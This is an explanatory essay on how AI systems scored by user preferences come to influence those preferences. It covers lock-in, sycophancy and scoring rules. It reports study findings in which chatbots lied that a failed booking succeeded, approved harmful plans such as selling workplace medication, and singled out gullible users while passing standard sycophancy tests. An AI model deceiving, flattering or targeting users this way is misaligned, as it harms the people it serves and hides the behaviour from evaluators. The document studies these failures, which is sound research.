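Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. This policy earned about as much reward as the trained recommender. Yet they retrained the recommender several times, and it learned to polarize people every time. So a recommender may learn to tamper even when doing so brings little extra engagement.

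The simulation can't show how common this is in reality, because the researchers built in the means of influence that the recommender learned to use. The experiment on X described earlier is evidence that a real feed can shift political opinions, but not that the algorithm shifted them because doing so increased engagement.

### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test with language models. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. They had it talk with users simulated by a second language model, which also rated the answers from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and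 repeated the process.

Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful behavior that earned good ratings. In one scenario, it was supposed to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see what the tool had done, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to suggest they might not want to go. In another, users described an addiction or a violent urge and rewarded the model for approving of it. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a gambling problem who was thinking of selling medication from work. The trained model called this "a temporary loan" and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

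Most real users would not reward advice like that, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that they rated harmful answers highly. These users' profiles hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them and give them harmful advice while treating everyone else properly. It learned to target users who liked red even when a liking for red or blue was the only difference between the profiles.

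In a further version, gameable and other users began with identical profiles and messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others. The score also led the model to harm people whose own ratings would have discouraged the behaviour, because it misclassified them as gameable.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the trained model switched from lying to subtler attempts to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity could not distinguish the model trained with 2% gameable users from the original. When the researchers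 had a model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues think this mostly doesn't count as changing people's preferences. They call it "feedback gaming", because the model exploits flaws in how users give ratings and does not alter the users in any deep or lasting way. The pharmacist, for example, wanted approval before the conversation began. A third scenario came closest to an influence incentive. In it, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they went ahead, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. The researchers describe that set-up as unrealistic.

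The experiments also don't test the long-horizon theorem. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became too unstable to produce more harm than before. The experiments do show that a model can learn whom to influence as well as how, so the average over all users can look fine even when the model serves a few of them badly.

### Sycophancy and user feedback since 2025

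Later research has concentrated on sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures it by how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it echoes the user's opinions, and how far it goes to protect the user's self-image. According to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a 2025 study of 11 models found that they protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more often than humans did. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models sided with the user whichever side the user took.

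Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on ratings. Perez and colleagues found it in models that had not been trained this way, but a later study did not find it in OpenAI's untuned models. The evidence that ratings can make sycophancy worse is stronger. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that annotators preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones a significant share of the time. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF could teach models to convince human raters that wrong answers were right. Such an answer changes the rater's beliefs before the rating, which is what the final-preference score rewards.

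*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier work had not established whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or their combination was at fault. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarizes that paper's answer as follows: if a model's agreeable answers already tend to earn high reward, the model that predicts ratings learns to treat agreement as a sign of quality, and further training amplifies it. *Via Negativa* concludes that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. That seems too strong, since developers could ask raters a different question, such as whether an answer is accurate. But more ratings based on the same question would probably not help.

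Training a chatbot for other qualities that people like, such as warmth, can also make it sycophantic, even if its developers never reward agreement. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised models' error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user stated a belief.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) shows a harmless version of the problem with real users. The researchers trained a chatbot to write messages that people would react to with "love". Users tended to send that reaction when a conversation was ending, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2% with moderate training and to 2.8% with more aggressive training, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn. The researchers suggest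 maximizing "love" only among answers that a separate model rates as helpful.

Flattering someone's existing opinions does not in itself change their preferences. But in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people wanted to keep the sycophantic kind of chatbot, which also weakened users' preference for confiding in friends and family. Ratings would have favoured that chatbot, and it would have influenced people even if nobody intended it to.

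### Is the changed person better off?

A defender of the current-preference score could accept this and still say that the AI should influence Bob. If the scores accurately measure how content he is, influencing him leads to one bad step and then contentment at every later step. Leaving him alone would give up that contentment because of the distaste of a self who need exist for only one step. We accept this reasoning when parents take reluctant children to swimming lessons, and few people would mind if the AI trainer got Diana off the couch. Under this score, each self also has authority over only the time it lives through, so no earlier self can dictate to a later one. If the result still seems wrong, the defender can say that this is because we dislike conspiracy theories and doubt that influenced Bob is really content, in which case the mistake is in the numbers rather than the rule.

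Carroll and colleagues point out that this defence assumes that contentment adds up over time and that scores from different selves are on a common scale.

Philosophers dispute the first assumption, that well-being adds up over time. James Griffin criticized this "totting-up" view in 1986, and Connie Rosati has discussed the idea that the story people can tell about their lives contributes to their well-being in its own right. If it does, ten contented years that began with a deception may be worth less than ten that didn't, even if every day felt the same. The theorem depends on the assumption, because the AI's lead grows without limit only if the thousandth contented day counts as much as the first. But this is a weak objection to the current-preference score, since its main rivals add up steps too. Someone who cares about how Bob came to be content could score his whole history instead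 of summing its steps, but they would no longer be using the current-preference score.

The second assumption is more vulnerable. If we divide all of influenced Bob's scores by 20, he gives +5 for conspiracy content and −5 for being left alone, but he still ranks every possible plan as he did before. We therefore cannot tell from his choices whether his numbers should be 100 or 5, yet the AI's decision depends on which we use. With the smaller numbers, steady influence earns −100 + 5(H − 1), which is less than 10H at any horizon, so the AI leaves him alone forever. The final-preference score has the same weakness. Only one self judges each outcome, but to choose between outcomes the AI must still compare influenced Bob's 100H with natural Bob's 10H.

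A defender could reply that contentment is real and researchers should measure it directly. That would help if they had a measure that stayed accurate as the person changed. Engagement isn't one, because people can grow more attached to an AI while liking it less, as some did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

Even with perfect measurement, the defender would still face the example in which both selves want the AI to do nothing. The defender has to say that the AI should override them both because the changed person would be more content. Carroll and colleagues would respect the person's own judgment, on the grounds that each self could have included that contentment in its scores. But the example is less decisive than it looks, because the model leaves out whether the original person would like to become someone who enjoys everything more.

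### Selves that exaggerate

Another defense of the current-preference score is that −100 may be too mild a score for natural Bob to give if he truly dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. He should consider how long the change would last and object in proportion. Over ten steps, any score below −800 for the first step would make the AI leave him alone, so he could give −1,000.

Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, in which people misreport their preferences to get the result they want. If natural Bob may adjust his numbers to win, influenced Bob may too. If influenced Bob raises his score for conspiracy content from 100 to 200, the total for influence becomes −1,000 + 9 × 200 = 800, compared with 100 for doing nothing. Natural Bob can answer with −2,000, influenced Bob can raise his score again, and neither has a reason to stop. The final numbers would depend on who answered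 last and wouldn't measure how content either of them was.

Limiting the scores would end the escalation, but whichever self comes first would always win. Suppose that scores must stay between −100 and +100 and that both selves exaggerate as much as they can. Natural Bob gives +100 for being left alone, so doing nothing earns 100H. Influence still earns 100H − 200, because natural Bob scores the first step at −100. Doing nothing therefore wins by 200 points at every horizon. The limit protects natural Bob from conspiracy theories, but it also keeps Diana on the couch. Giving some selves more weight than others would change the result again, but the weights would need to be justified.

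Real people rarely calculate like this, and clicks are harder to exaggerate on purpose than ratings. But the defence works only if scores are honest as well as comparable, and a person who knows that an AI will act on their ratings has a reason to exaggerate them. Alice had such a reason when she asked her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, because she wanted her current preferences to override the ones she expected to have later.

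## What follows if it is scored by initial preferences?

The initial-preference score would grant Alice's wish and go further, because it gives everyone's starting self the last word on everything. If θ₀ is the person's state of mind before the AI acts, the score is

Σₜ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), with t running from 0 to H − 1.

The subscript on R stays the same throughout, so the AI cannot raise its score by making Alice more lenient. Even if it soothed her worries about her health, the preferences she had while worried would still determine the score of every dinner. If later preferences don't count, the AI seems to have nothing to gain by changing them.

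Carroll and colleagues show that an AI scored by a person's initial preferences can have a strong reason to stop those preferences from changing, and that it may change them anyway while giving the person what they originally wanted.

### Bob from two starting points

Over ten steps, Bob's scores depend on who he was at the start:

| Bob's state of mind at the start | Do nothing for 10 steps | Influence for 10 steps |
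|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | −1,000 |
| Influenced | −1,000 | 1,000 |

If Bob starts out natural, the AI leaves him alone at any horizon, which is an advantage over the current-preference score. The initial-preference score also doesn't require comparing natural Bob's points with influenced Bob's, because only the initial Bob's points count. Doubling all of those points would not change the best plan.

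Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers find out what he wants. The AI's best plan is then to show him conspiracy content at every step, because he would recover if it left him alone. Carroll and colleagues also consider a small chance that he recovers anyway. Once recovered, natural Bob would score the next conspiracy video at −100, but the AI still counts it as +100 and draws him back in.

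The current-preference score would also keep an influenced Bob as he is, so the initial-preference score is no worse in that respect. But the outcome it favors depends entirely on when someone measured his preferences. The same problem arises with Diana and her AI trainer. The trainer never nudges her if the developers ask what she wants while she is on the couch, but it nudges her every time if they ask after a workout. The rule doesn't specify when they should ask.

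### Lock-in

Carroll and colleagues call what happens to influenced Bob "reward lock-in". They adapted the term from "value lock-in", which Toby Ord and William MacAskill have used for whole societies whose values become fixed, perhaps because of advanced AI. Reward lock-in happens to one person, when an AI holds them to preferences they would otherwise have outgrown.

Their more realistic example is a therapy chatbot. Its developers learn what a user called Charlie currently likes to hear, then train the chatbot on long simulated conversations to maximize his approval, which they always predict from these initial preferences. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have questioned them later. This is an especially serious fault in a therapist, because clients come to therapy to change.

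An AI can have a reason to keep someone's preferences fixed even when the score doesn't directly measure their later preferences, because preferences affect what people do, and what they do affects the score. In the cooking game described earlier, suppose the player starts out caring only about delivering plates of soup. They wander into a corner of the kitchen and notice that they could drop an onion into a pot on the way back. In the model, delivering that onion would make them care about onions and plates equally. They would then spend more time on onions, which earn no credit under their original preferences. A robot scored by those original preferences therefore blocks the player from the onions, even when delivering one would help the team, instead of from the plates, as it did under the current-preference score.

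An assistant might also keep people's preferences fixed without blocking anything that would change them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that satisfies people's current preferences too perfectly may remove the friction and challenges that lead them to refine those preferences. This is an argument rather than a finding, and it would be hard to test because someone who would have changed their mind but didn't looks exactly like someone who was never going to. Detecting lock-in would require a no-AI comparison, which most trials lack.

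### When serving the old preferences changes the person

Carroll and colleagues adapt their other counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man called Derek has one great ambition, which is to be a poet, and he wants this even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike being one.

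Derek's initial preferences rate writing poetry as the best thing he could do, so the best policy under this score is to push him into it and keep pushing. Once his preferences have changed, Derek scores each step of his new life at −10, so 100 steps total −1,000 by his own later judgment. The AI doesn't count these later scores, and it would do the same thing if he scored each step at −1,000. Carroll and colleagues therefore say that scoring by initial preferences can be arbitrarily bad for the person after the change.

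The AI isn't trying to make Derek dislike poetry; his change of mind is a side effect of giving him what he wanted. But every best policy produces that side effect, so by the definition used here the score creates an influence incentive. The current-preference score does better in this case because it counts the −10s, which makes leaving Derek alone the best policy. Neither score is safer in general, though, because the current-preference score does worse in the case of natural Bob.

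A second example, which Carroll and colleagues admit is rather implausible, has simpler arithmetic. A man always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for. He aims for two, drinks one, and scores each day at −1 because he misses his target. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Each day then scores a perfect 0 by his original preferences but −5 by his new ones, because he is anxious and still misses his target.

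The outcome can be defended as what Derek asked for only if he understood what he was choosing. He did want to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness, and plenty of people knowingly choose a hard vocation. But the philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences change a person's values and that nobody can know beforehand what those experiences are like. Tomašev and colleagues draw on her argument to suggest that AI systems will mostly lack access to such experiences as well. Even if Derek did understand, his ambition justifies only the first push. After he has been miserable for a year, the assistant can ask him what he wants, and it would be strange for it to consult a record of his old ambition instead.

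### Which methods come close to this score?

Developers come close to scoring an AI by initial preferences when they learn what someone wants once and then train the AI to maximize it over long interactions. Leike and colleagues described this approach, called reward modeling, in 2018. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their past behaviour, is similar as long as demonstrating the behaviour doesn't change what they want. A 2021 design by Everitt and colleagues, which makes an AI ignore its own influence on the preferences it serves, is also similar. Carroll and colleagues stress that these methods only loosely match scoring by initial preferences. In practice the feedback usually comes from many people at many times, so the learned reward function is a mixture that doesn't represent any one person's initial preferences.

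Assistants with long memories can serve old preferences by accident. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether language models keep up with users whose preferences change over months of conversation. When a user mentioned a life event that changed a preference, that conversation never stated the new preference, so the models had to infer it. All 25 frontier models sometimes answered with a preference that the user no longer held. Every model was less accurate when given only selected passages from the conversations, such as the most recent or most relevant ones, than when given the whole history. A dedicated memory system did no better than the whole history.

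Following every change would be a mistake too. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analyzes 1,554 histories, each tracking one persona's interest in one category. In 77% of them, the persona kept coming back to the category, so the old record remained a good guide. In 13%, the interest faded, so an assistant should have given the old record less weight. Sudden bursts of interest were the hardest to interpret because they could reflect a passing need or the start of a lasting interest.

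An assistant with an outdated picture of someone is annoying, but the person can usually correct it. The problem is more serious when the correction doesn't work. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) examines assistants that, without the user's permission, let what they have learned about the user override the user's current request. It presents this as the opposite of sycophancy. In its experiments, models differed in how much authority they gave the user's history. Alice's assistant would not have the same fault if it refused her fast food because she had specifically told it to, since she had authorized the refusal.

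### Why retraining may not help

Asking people again every so often and retraining the AI on their new answers is a partial remedy. It works if the person has changed in spite of the AI. But the preferences that count as "initial" in the second round are partly the product of the first. If the AI has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy content in every new survey, and the AI will be retrained to keep providing it.

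*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar loop for whole populations, in which language models learn from what people write, influence what people believe, and then learn from the influenced beliefs. The paper reports that in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the variety of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly and stayed lower after the release of new GPT versions trained on more recent human data. The timing fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also change who uses a chatbot and for what, so the drop is weak evidence that anyone's beliefs narrowed. It is even weaker evidence for the paper's larger claim that people will converge on false beliefs.

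At the limit, retraining would mean reading the person's preferences afresh at every step. The AI would plan ahead using the latest reading, take one action, and then read again. This differs from maximizing the current-preference score, because each plan is scored by a single set of preferences, so the AI gains nothing by planning to change them. Carroll and colleagues find that Natural Bob is safe at every planning horizon. Derek's assistant still pushes him into poetry, but it stops once he is unhappy there. Influenced Bob, however, always stays influenced. Frequent updates help people who object to what the AI is doing once their preferences have changed, but not people who have come to approve of it.

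### Present aims and self-binding

According to the self-interest theory, a rational person does what is best for them over their whole life. The theory puts great weight on whose life something happens in, but none on when in that life it happens. Parfit thought this combination was hard to defend. If someone can decline to care about strangers because they are other people, they could also decline to care about their own old age because it is another time. He preferred *present-aim theory*, according to which people's reasons depend on what they care about when they act, with no special weight for what they will care about later. His version added that some aims are irrational to have.

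Carroll and colleagues consider present-aim theory broadly equivalent to the initial-preference score, but suggest that the match may hold only when the AI reads the person's preferences again at each step. That qualification matters because, after a year as a poet, Derek wants to stop, and by Parfit's theory his present aims are the ones that give him reasons. Likewise, Alice has reason to commit herself on the day she makes her first request, and reason to get out of that commitment on the evening she wants fast food. The theory explains why she acts as she does each time, but it does not settle which Alice her assistant should obey, and it does not support a score that goes on using θ₀ for years.

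Still, people sometimes want their earlier preferences to override their later ones. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he begs, they do, and they untie him once the ship has passed the island. If they had satisfied the preferences he had while he heard the song, he would have died.

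Alice's request has the same structure. People who know they tend to give in when a temptation is within reach may want an assistant that sticks to their original request. An assistant scored by current preferences can't reliably give them that help.

But the story of Ulysses justifies much less than scoring by initial preferences requires. He asked to be bound, against a danger he had foreseen, and only until the ship was past it. Scoring by initial preferences would bind people who never asked, in every matter, until the horizon ends. Derek did not ask anyone to hold him to poetry. Alice did ask for help, but she set no end date. If her doctor later tells her that she has recovered, it is hard to see why her assistant should keep refusing. It could instead let her cancel the rule with a day's notice, which would give a craving time to pass but still let her act on a considered change of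 mind.

### Static and dynamic alignment in a whole population

Static alignment fits an AI to what people want at one time, while dynamic alignment updates the AI as people change. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, argue that static objectives will fail as societies change, for instance as people become more concerned about the environment. They also note that people often compromise on their values temporarily. An employee who values honesty may withhold information from a client during a negotiation because a manager said to. The speed of updating therefore matters, because an assistant that updated immediately would wrongly conclude that this employee no longer cares about honesty. Tracking people's changing preferences also puts their privacy at risk. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*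 points out that a system can infer someone's health or politics from innocuous-looking tastes.

In July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a mathematical model of a population in which everyone has a personal assistant, and the speed of updating is one of its settings. The model represents values as points in space and tracks three of them for each person:

- E, the values that best suit current social conditions;
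- V, the values the person holds;
- M, the assistant's picture of the person's values.

At each step, the assistant moves its picture part of the way towards the person's actual values:

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V(t) − M(t)).

The person's values change as well:

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t)) + social influence + random exploration.

Here λ is how fast the assistant learns, w is how fast people adapt to conditions through their own experience, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls people towards its picture of them. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but acknowledge that this is an unusual use of the term. Social influence pulls each person towards the average of their neighbours.

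Because M is a moving average of past values, the assistant keeps people close to the values they have recently held. This constrains them less than the initial-preference score, which corresponds to λ = 0, where M never changes.

One case is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose that conditions shift steadily by v per step, and leave out social influence and random exploration. Eventually E, V and M all move at speed v, with constant gaps between them. The assistant's picture moves by λ(V − M) per step, so V − M = v/λ. The person's values move by w(E − V) − α(V − M), which must also equal v. Putting v/λ in place of V − M gives the distance by which people's values trail behind conditions:

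E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ).

This agrees with the paper's derivation, which gives the lag as v(α + λ)/(λw). With the paper's default settings (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1), the lag is 0.08, twice the 0.04 it would be if the assistant had no pull. If the assistant learned ten times more slowly, the lag would be 0.44. If it never learned, the lag would grow forever, because people's values would move at only w/(w + α) of the speed of conditions, which is one third here. Tomašev and colleagues prove that leaving out social influence makes no difference to the average person in populations where everyone faces the same conditions.

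The users in this model are unlikely to notice the problem. They use an assistant less when its picture of them is out of date, but the gap between that picture and the user is only v/λ, or 0.02, and it doesn't grow with the assistant's pull. At the default settings, they keep using the assistant 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", in which the person and the assistant agree with each other while both fall behind. A sycophantic assistant would make the trap worse by hiding the gap.

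The full simulations typically followed 1,000 pairs of users and assistants for 10,000 steps. Utility measured how well people's values, and the assistants acting for them, fitted current conditions. A stronger pull lowered utility when conditions drifted and slowed recovery when they changed suddenly. Recovery times rose sharply where α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In one run with an extreme shock, a population with α = 0.1 soon recovered, while one with α = 0.5 appeared trapped in its old values and kept relying on its assistants.

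"Trapped" overstates that result. The run ended 120 steps after the shock, and the paper proves that the effects of any single shock eventually die away. If the other settings were the defaults, the update rules imply that about 37% of the gap remained at the end for the strongly influenced population and about 6% for the other, and that both gaps were still shrinking. In this model, lock-in is a long delay that becomes permanent only if the assistant stops learning.

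The delay could spread to society as a whole. In an extension of the model, social conditions depend partly on people's values, as when institutions respond to public opinion. If institutions adapt as fast as people do (0.05) and assistants have no pull, conditions change at half the speed they otherwise would. The default pull reduces that fraction to a third.

Tomašev and colleagues also prove that, under steady drift, any increase in the assistant's pull makes things worse. But this follows largely from how they built the model, in which conditions define which values are right and the assistant can only pull people back towards their past, not help them adapt. They acknowledge that some social changes, such as the erosion of human rights, are harmful, and that attachment to older values might then protect people. In a model that allowed for such changes, some lock-in would raise utility.

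Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the assistant's pull on a person's values and speeding up its learning whenever those values fall behind conditions. In their simulations, doing both worked better than weakening the pull alone, because an assistant with an outdated picture of people's values drew them back toward those values once its pull returned. To apply this remedy, a real assistant would have to know which values suit the conditions, and the researchers accept that it could only estimate this from indirect signals.

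## What follows if it is scored by the preferences people would have had without it?

An AI scored by initial preferences may hold people to wishes they would have outgrown, and one scored by current preferences may change what people want. The baseline-preference score seems to avoid both problems because it uses what the person would have wanted at each step if the AI had done nothing. Alice's assistant should eventually order the fast food if she would have lost interest in healthy eating anyway, but not if she lost interest only because the assistant soothed her worries.

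### Influence as a difference from the baseline

Carroll and colleagues begin with a policy that does nothing at every step. Call it π₀. People still change under π₀, partly by chance, so the no-AI baseline is a probability distribution over the sequences of states of mind a person might go through. A policy π *influences* the person if it produces a different distribution:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀).

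A scoring rule creates an influence incentive if this is true of every policy that is best under the rule.

By this definition, an AI can influence people by keeping them as they are. For example, a therapy chatbot influences Charlie if it encourages habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. The definition also doesn't depend on the AI's motive. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. It gains nothing by changing anyone, but if its random behaviour happens to change people, rewarding it this way still creates an influence incentive. Earlier definitions would have called this an accidental side effect, but Carroll and colleagues count it because side effects can also be harmful.

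Comparing probabilities can hide changes to individual lives, though. Suppose Alice had an even chance of becoming a vegetarian, depending on which of two friends she met first. An assistant that always reversed the outcome would leave the chance at one half, so this definition would not count it as influencing her.

### The score, and what it does for Bob

The baseline-preference score is

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), with t running from 0 to H − 1.

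The inner sum covers every state of mind the person might have been in at step t without the AI, and weights each one's reward by its probability. This hypothetical person judges the real actions and their results. The AI can't change the probabilities, so it can't raise its score by making the person easier to please. The score still allows for growth, because the hypothetical person can change over time.

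If Bob starts out natural, he would have stayed natural without the AI. Natural Bob therefore judges every step, and the AI leaves him alone, as it does under the initial-preference score. The two scores come apart if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist. Left alone, he would recover after one step, so influenced Bob judges the first step and natural Bob judges the rest:

| Plan for ten steps | Baseline-preference score |
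|---|---|
| Influence every time | 100 − 900 = −800 |
| Do nothing | −100 + 90 = −10 |
| Influence once, then do nothing | 100 + 90 = 190 |

Under this score, the AI shows a conspiracy theorist one last conspiracy video and then stops, whereas an AI scored by his initial preferences would keep him a conspiracy theorist permanently. Even the best plan under this score counts as influence, because it delays his recovery by a step.

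An uncertain baseline causes more trouble. Suppose Bob's friends might have converted him anyway, and that the chance of his being a conspiracy theorist at a given step, without the AI, is p. Doing nothing at that step scores 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. Influencing him scores −100(1 − p) + 100p, or 200p − 100, which is higher when p exceeds 11/31, about 35%. At 40%, the AI shows him the content whether or not his friends have converted him, even though he would probably have stayed natural without the AI. The result also depends on putting natural Bob's 10 and influenced Bob's 100 on a common scale, the same comparison that made the current-preference score so fragile.

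### Derek, clickbait and a stricter rule

Derek's assistant still pushes him into poetry. Left alone, he would never have become a poet or found out that he dislikes being one, so he would still have the ambition and would approve of every step. Similarly, a reader may enjoy clickbait until it destroys their trust in the feed. Without the clickbait, they would have kept that trust, and a trusting reader scores clickbait highly. In both cases, the AI's actions score well because they are judged by the preferences the person would have had without experiencing their effects.

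In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed a similar training method that scores an AI's actions as if the person's preferences had developed as they would under a default action. They acknowledge that an AI trained this way may still change preferences systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else.

Carroll and colleagues therefore consider a stricter rule. The AI maximizes the current-preference score, but it may choose only among policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been:

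maximize E[ Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀).

The idea is that serving people's current preferences is reasonable once the AI can no longer choose what those preferences will be. In the paper's main examples, the two rules recommend the following:

| Case | Baseline-preference score | Strict variant |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, who starts out natural | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
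| Derek | Push him into poetry | Leave him alone |
| The clickbait reader | Serve clickbait | Serve ordinary news |
| Diana, tired on the couch | Leave her there | Leave her there |
| The man who misses his water target | Make him anxious | Leave him alone |

Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the do-nothing action, so inaction is optimal in every row under the strict variant. They report that in most of their examples it is the only optimal policy.

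Toy examples exaggerate this problem, because almost any action in them changes the person. A real assistant can book a table without changing anyone's outlook. But θ includes beliefs and moods, so even an accurate weather forecast would break the rule if it changed whether someone wanted the assistant to order an umbrella. Developers could take beliefs out of θ, but then the rule would no longer stop the AI from deceiving people.

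A limit on influence would be less drastic than a ban. Kanwal and Tran propose choosing a distance d between states of mind, then requiring that

Σₜ d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]) ≤ B,

where π₀ can be any baseline policy the designers choose. B is a budget for total influence, and a second limit applies to each step so that people don't change too fast. This would permit the weather forecast. However, because it compares only average states of mind, shifts in opposite directions can cancel out.

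### Tutors and therapists

Carroll and colleagues note that changing people may be the main reason to use some systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots. The strict variant would make a tutor useless. The baseline-preference score permits a tutor to change a student but gives it no credit for doing so. Suppose a student finds history boring and would have continued to without the tutor. A good tutor might get her to love the subject, but the score would still rate every lesson by the preferences she would have had otherwise, including a preference for shorter lessons.

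Charlie's therapy chatbot does better under this score than under the initial-preference score if he would have come to question his habits of thought on his own. From the time he would have started, the chatbot is scored by the preferences of a Charlie who questions them. But many people go to a therapist because they don't expect to change without help, and for them the score keeps using preferences shaped by the problem they came with.

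A defender could reply that this scoring already counts people's wishes to change. A man who gambles and wishes he could stop would rate help with stopping highly, and so would the man he would have been without the AI. This reply works for people who want the help on offer, but not for Diana on her couch or for anyone whose preferences are themselves the problem. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient where existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, and that preserving someone's agency may then require intervening.

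### What does "without the AI" mean?

In the mathematics, doing nothing is one of the available actions, but a real feed has to show something, so someone has to choose what counts as doing nothing. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues chose ordinary news as the default because a recommender that ranks posts by upvotes would probably show it, and they call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

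The result depends on the choice of default. If the default is news, the hypothetical reader stays trusting and the baseline-preference score favours clickbait. If the default is clickbait, the hypothetical reader soon becomes disillusioned, and the score favours news after the first step. The strict variant has the opposite problem. With clickbait as the default, it would require the AI to disillusion the real reader at the same time as the hypothetical one.

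Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, took as their ideal the way people's preferences would develop if they had direct access to all content, could process all of it and had full control over how their preferences changed. Nobody can collect data from such people, so the researchers substituted a recommender that picks items at random. This removes any strategy from the feed, but it is far from the ideal, because a random feed mostly shows whatever the catalogue contains most of. The ideal itself is closer to what someone would want under perfect conditions than to what they would want without AI, since people without recommenders haven't read everything either.

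Researchers who study algorithmic amplification face the same choice. They study how far a platform's algorithm raises the exposure of some content above a neutral level, but they disagree about what is neutral. According to Carroll and colleagues' 2024 survey of related work, the most common comparison is probably a reverse-chronological feed, while other studies have used a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all.

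Two reasonable baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about an algorithm's effect. Suppose angry posts make up 20% of everything on a platform, 40% of what a user's contacts post and 30% of what the algorithm shows that user. The algorithm increases the share of angry posts by half compared with a random feed, but reduces it by a quarter compared with a chronological feed of the contacts' posts.

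A chronological feed can also carry the effects of the algorithm it replaces, because users keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to, as the experiment on X suggests. Removing the whole platform avoids that problem but measures more than the algorithm's effect, because it also takes away friends' posts. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized study in which people lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election. They became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being, but also consumed less news. If these people show what users would be like without Facebook, it is not obvious that an AI should defer to their preferences on every subject.

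Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that for education it might be a human tutor. An AI tutor could then change its students as much as a good teacher would. But this baseline includes influence, and choosing it means deciding that a teacher's influence is acceptable. If the rule penalizes any departure from the baseline, it also penalizes an AI that gets more students to love history than the teacher would have.

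Kanwal and Tran argue that systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral, because any design makes some actions easier and others harder. If so, measurement can't find a neutral baseline. Some comparisons are still less arbitrary than others. A company deciding whether to launch a chatbot can reasonably compare launching it with not launching it, and a company choosing between two ranking algorithms can compare them with each other. But it would be a mistake to treat either result as a general account of what people would have wanted.

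### When the baseline starts

Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that research on AI side effects, including work by Krakovna and colleagues, has a parallel problem. To stop an AI from damaging things that its reward function leaves out, a designer needs a reference point for damage. If the reference point is the world as it was at the start, the AI has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway, which in the case of preferences means locking them in. If it is the world as it would have been without the AI, the designer has to work out what that world would be like and from what date to assume the AI was absent.

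Farquhar and colleagues compare each action with a default action at the moment of choice, so their baseline already includes the effects of any earlier influence. Restarting the baseline this way can undo its main advantage. In the example where Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, suppose the AI recalculates the baseline-preference score at every step, starting from his current state. At the first step, it shows him one last video and plans to stop. At the second step, he is still a conspiracy theorist because of that video, so the same calculation again recommends showing him one last video. This repeats at every later step, so he never recovers.

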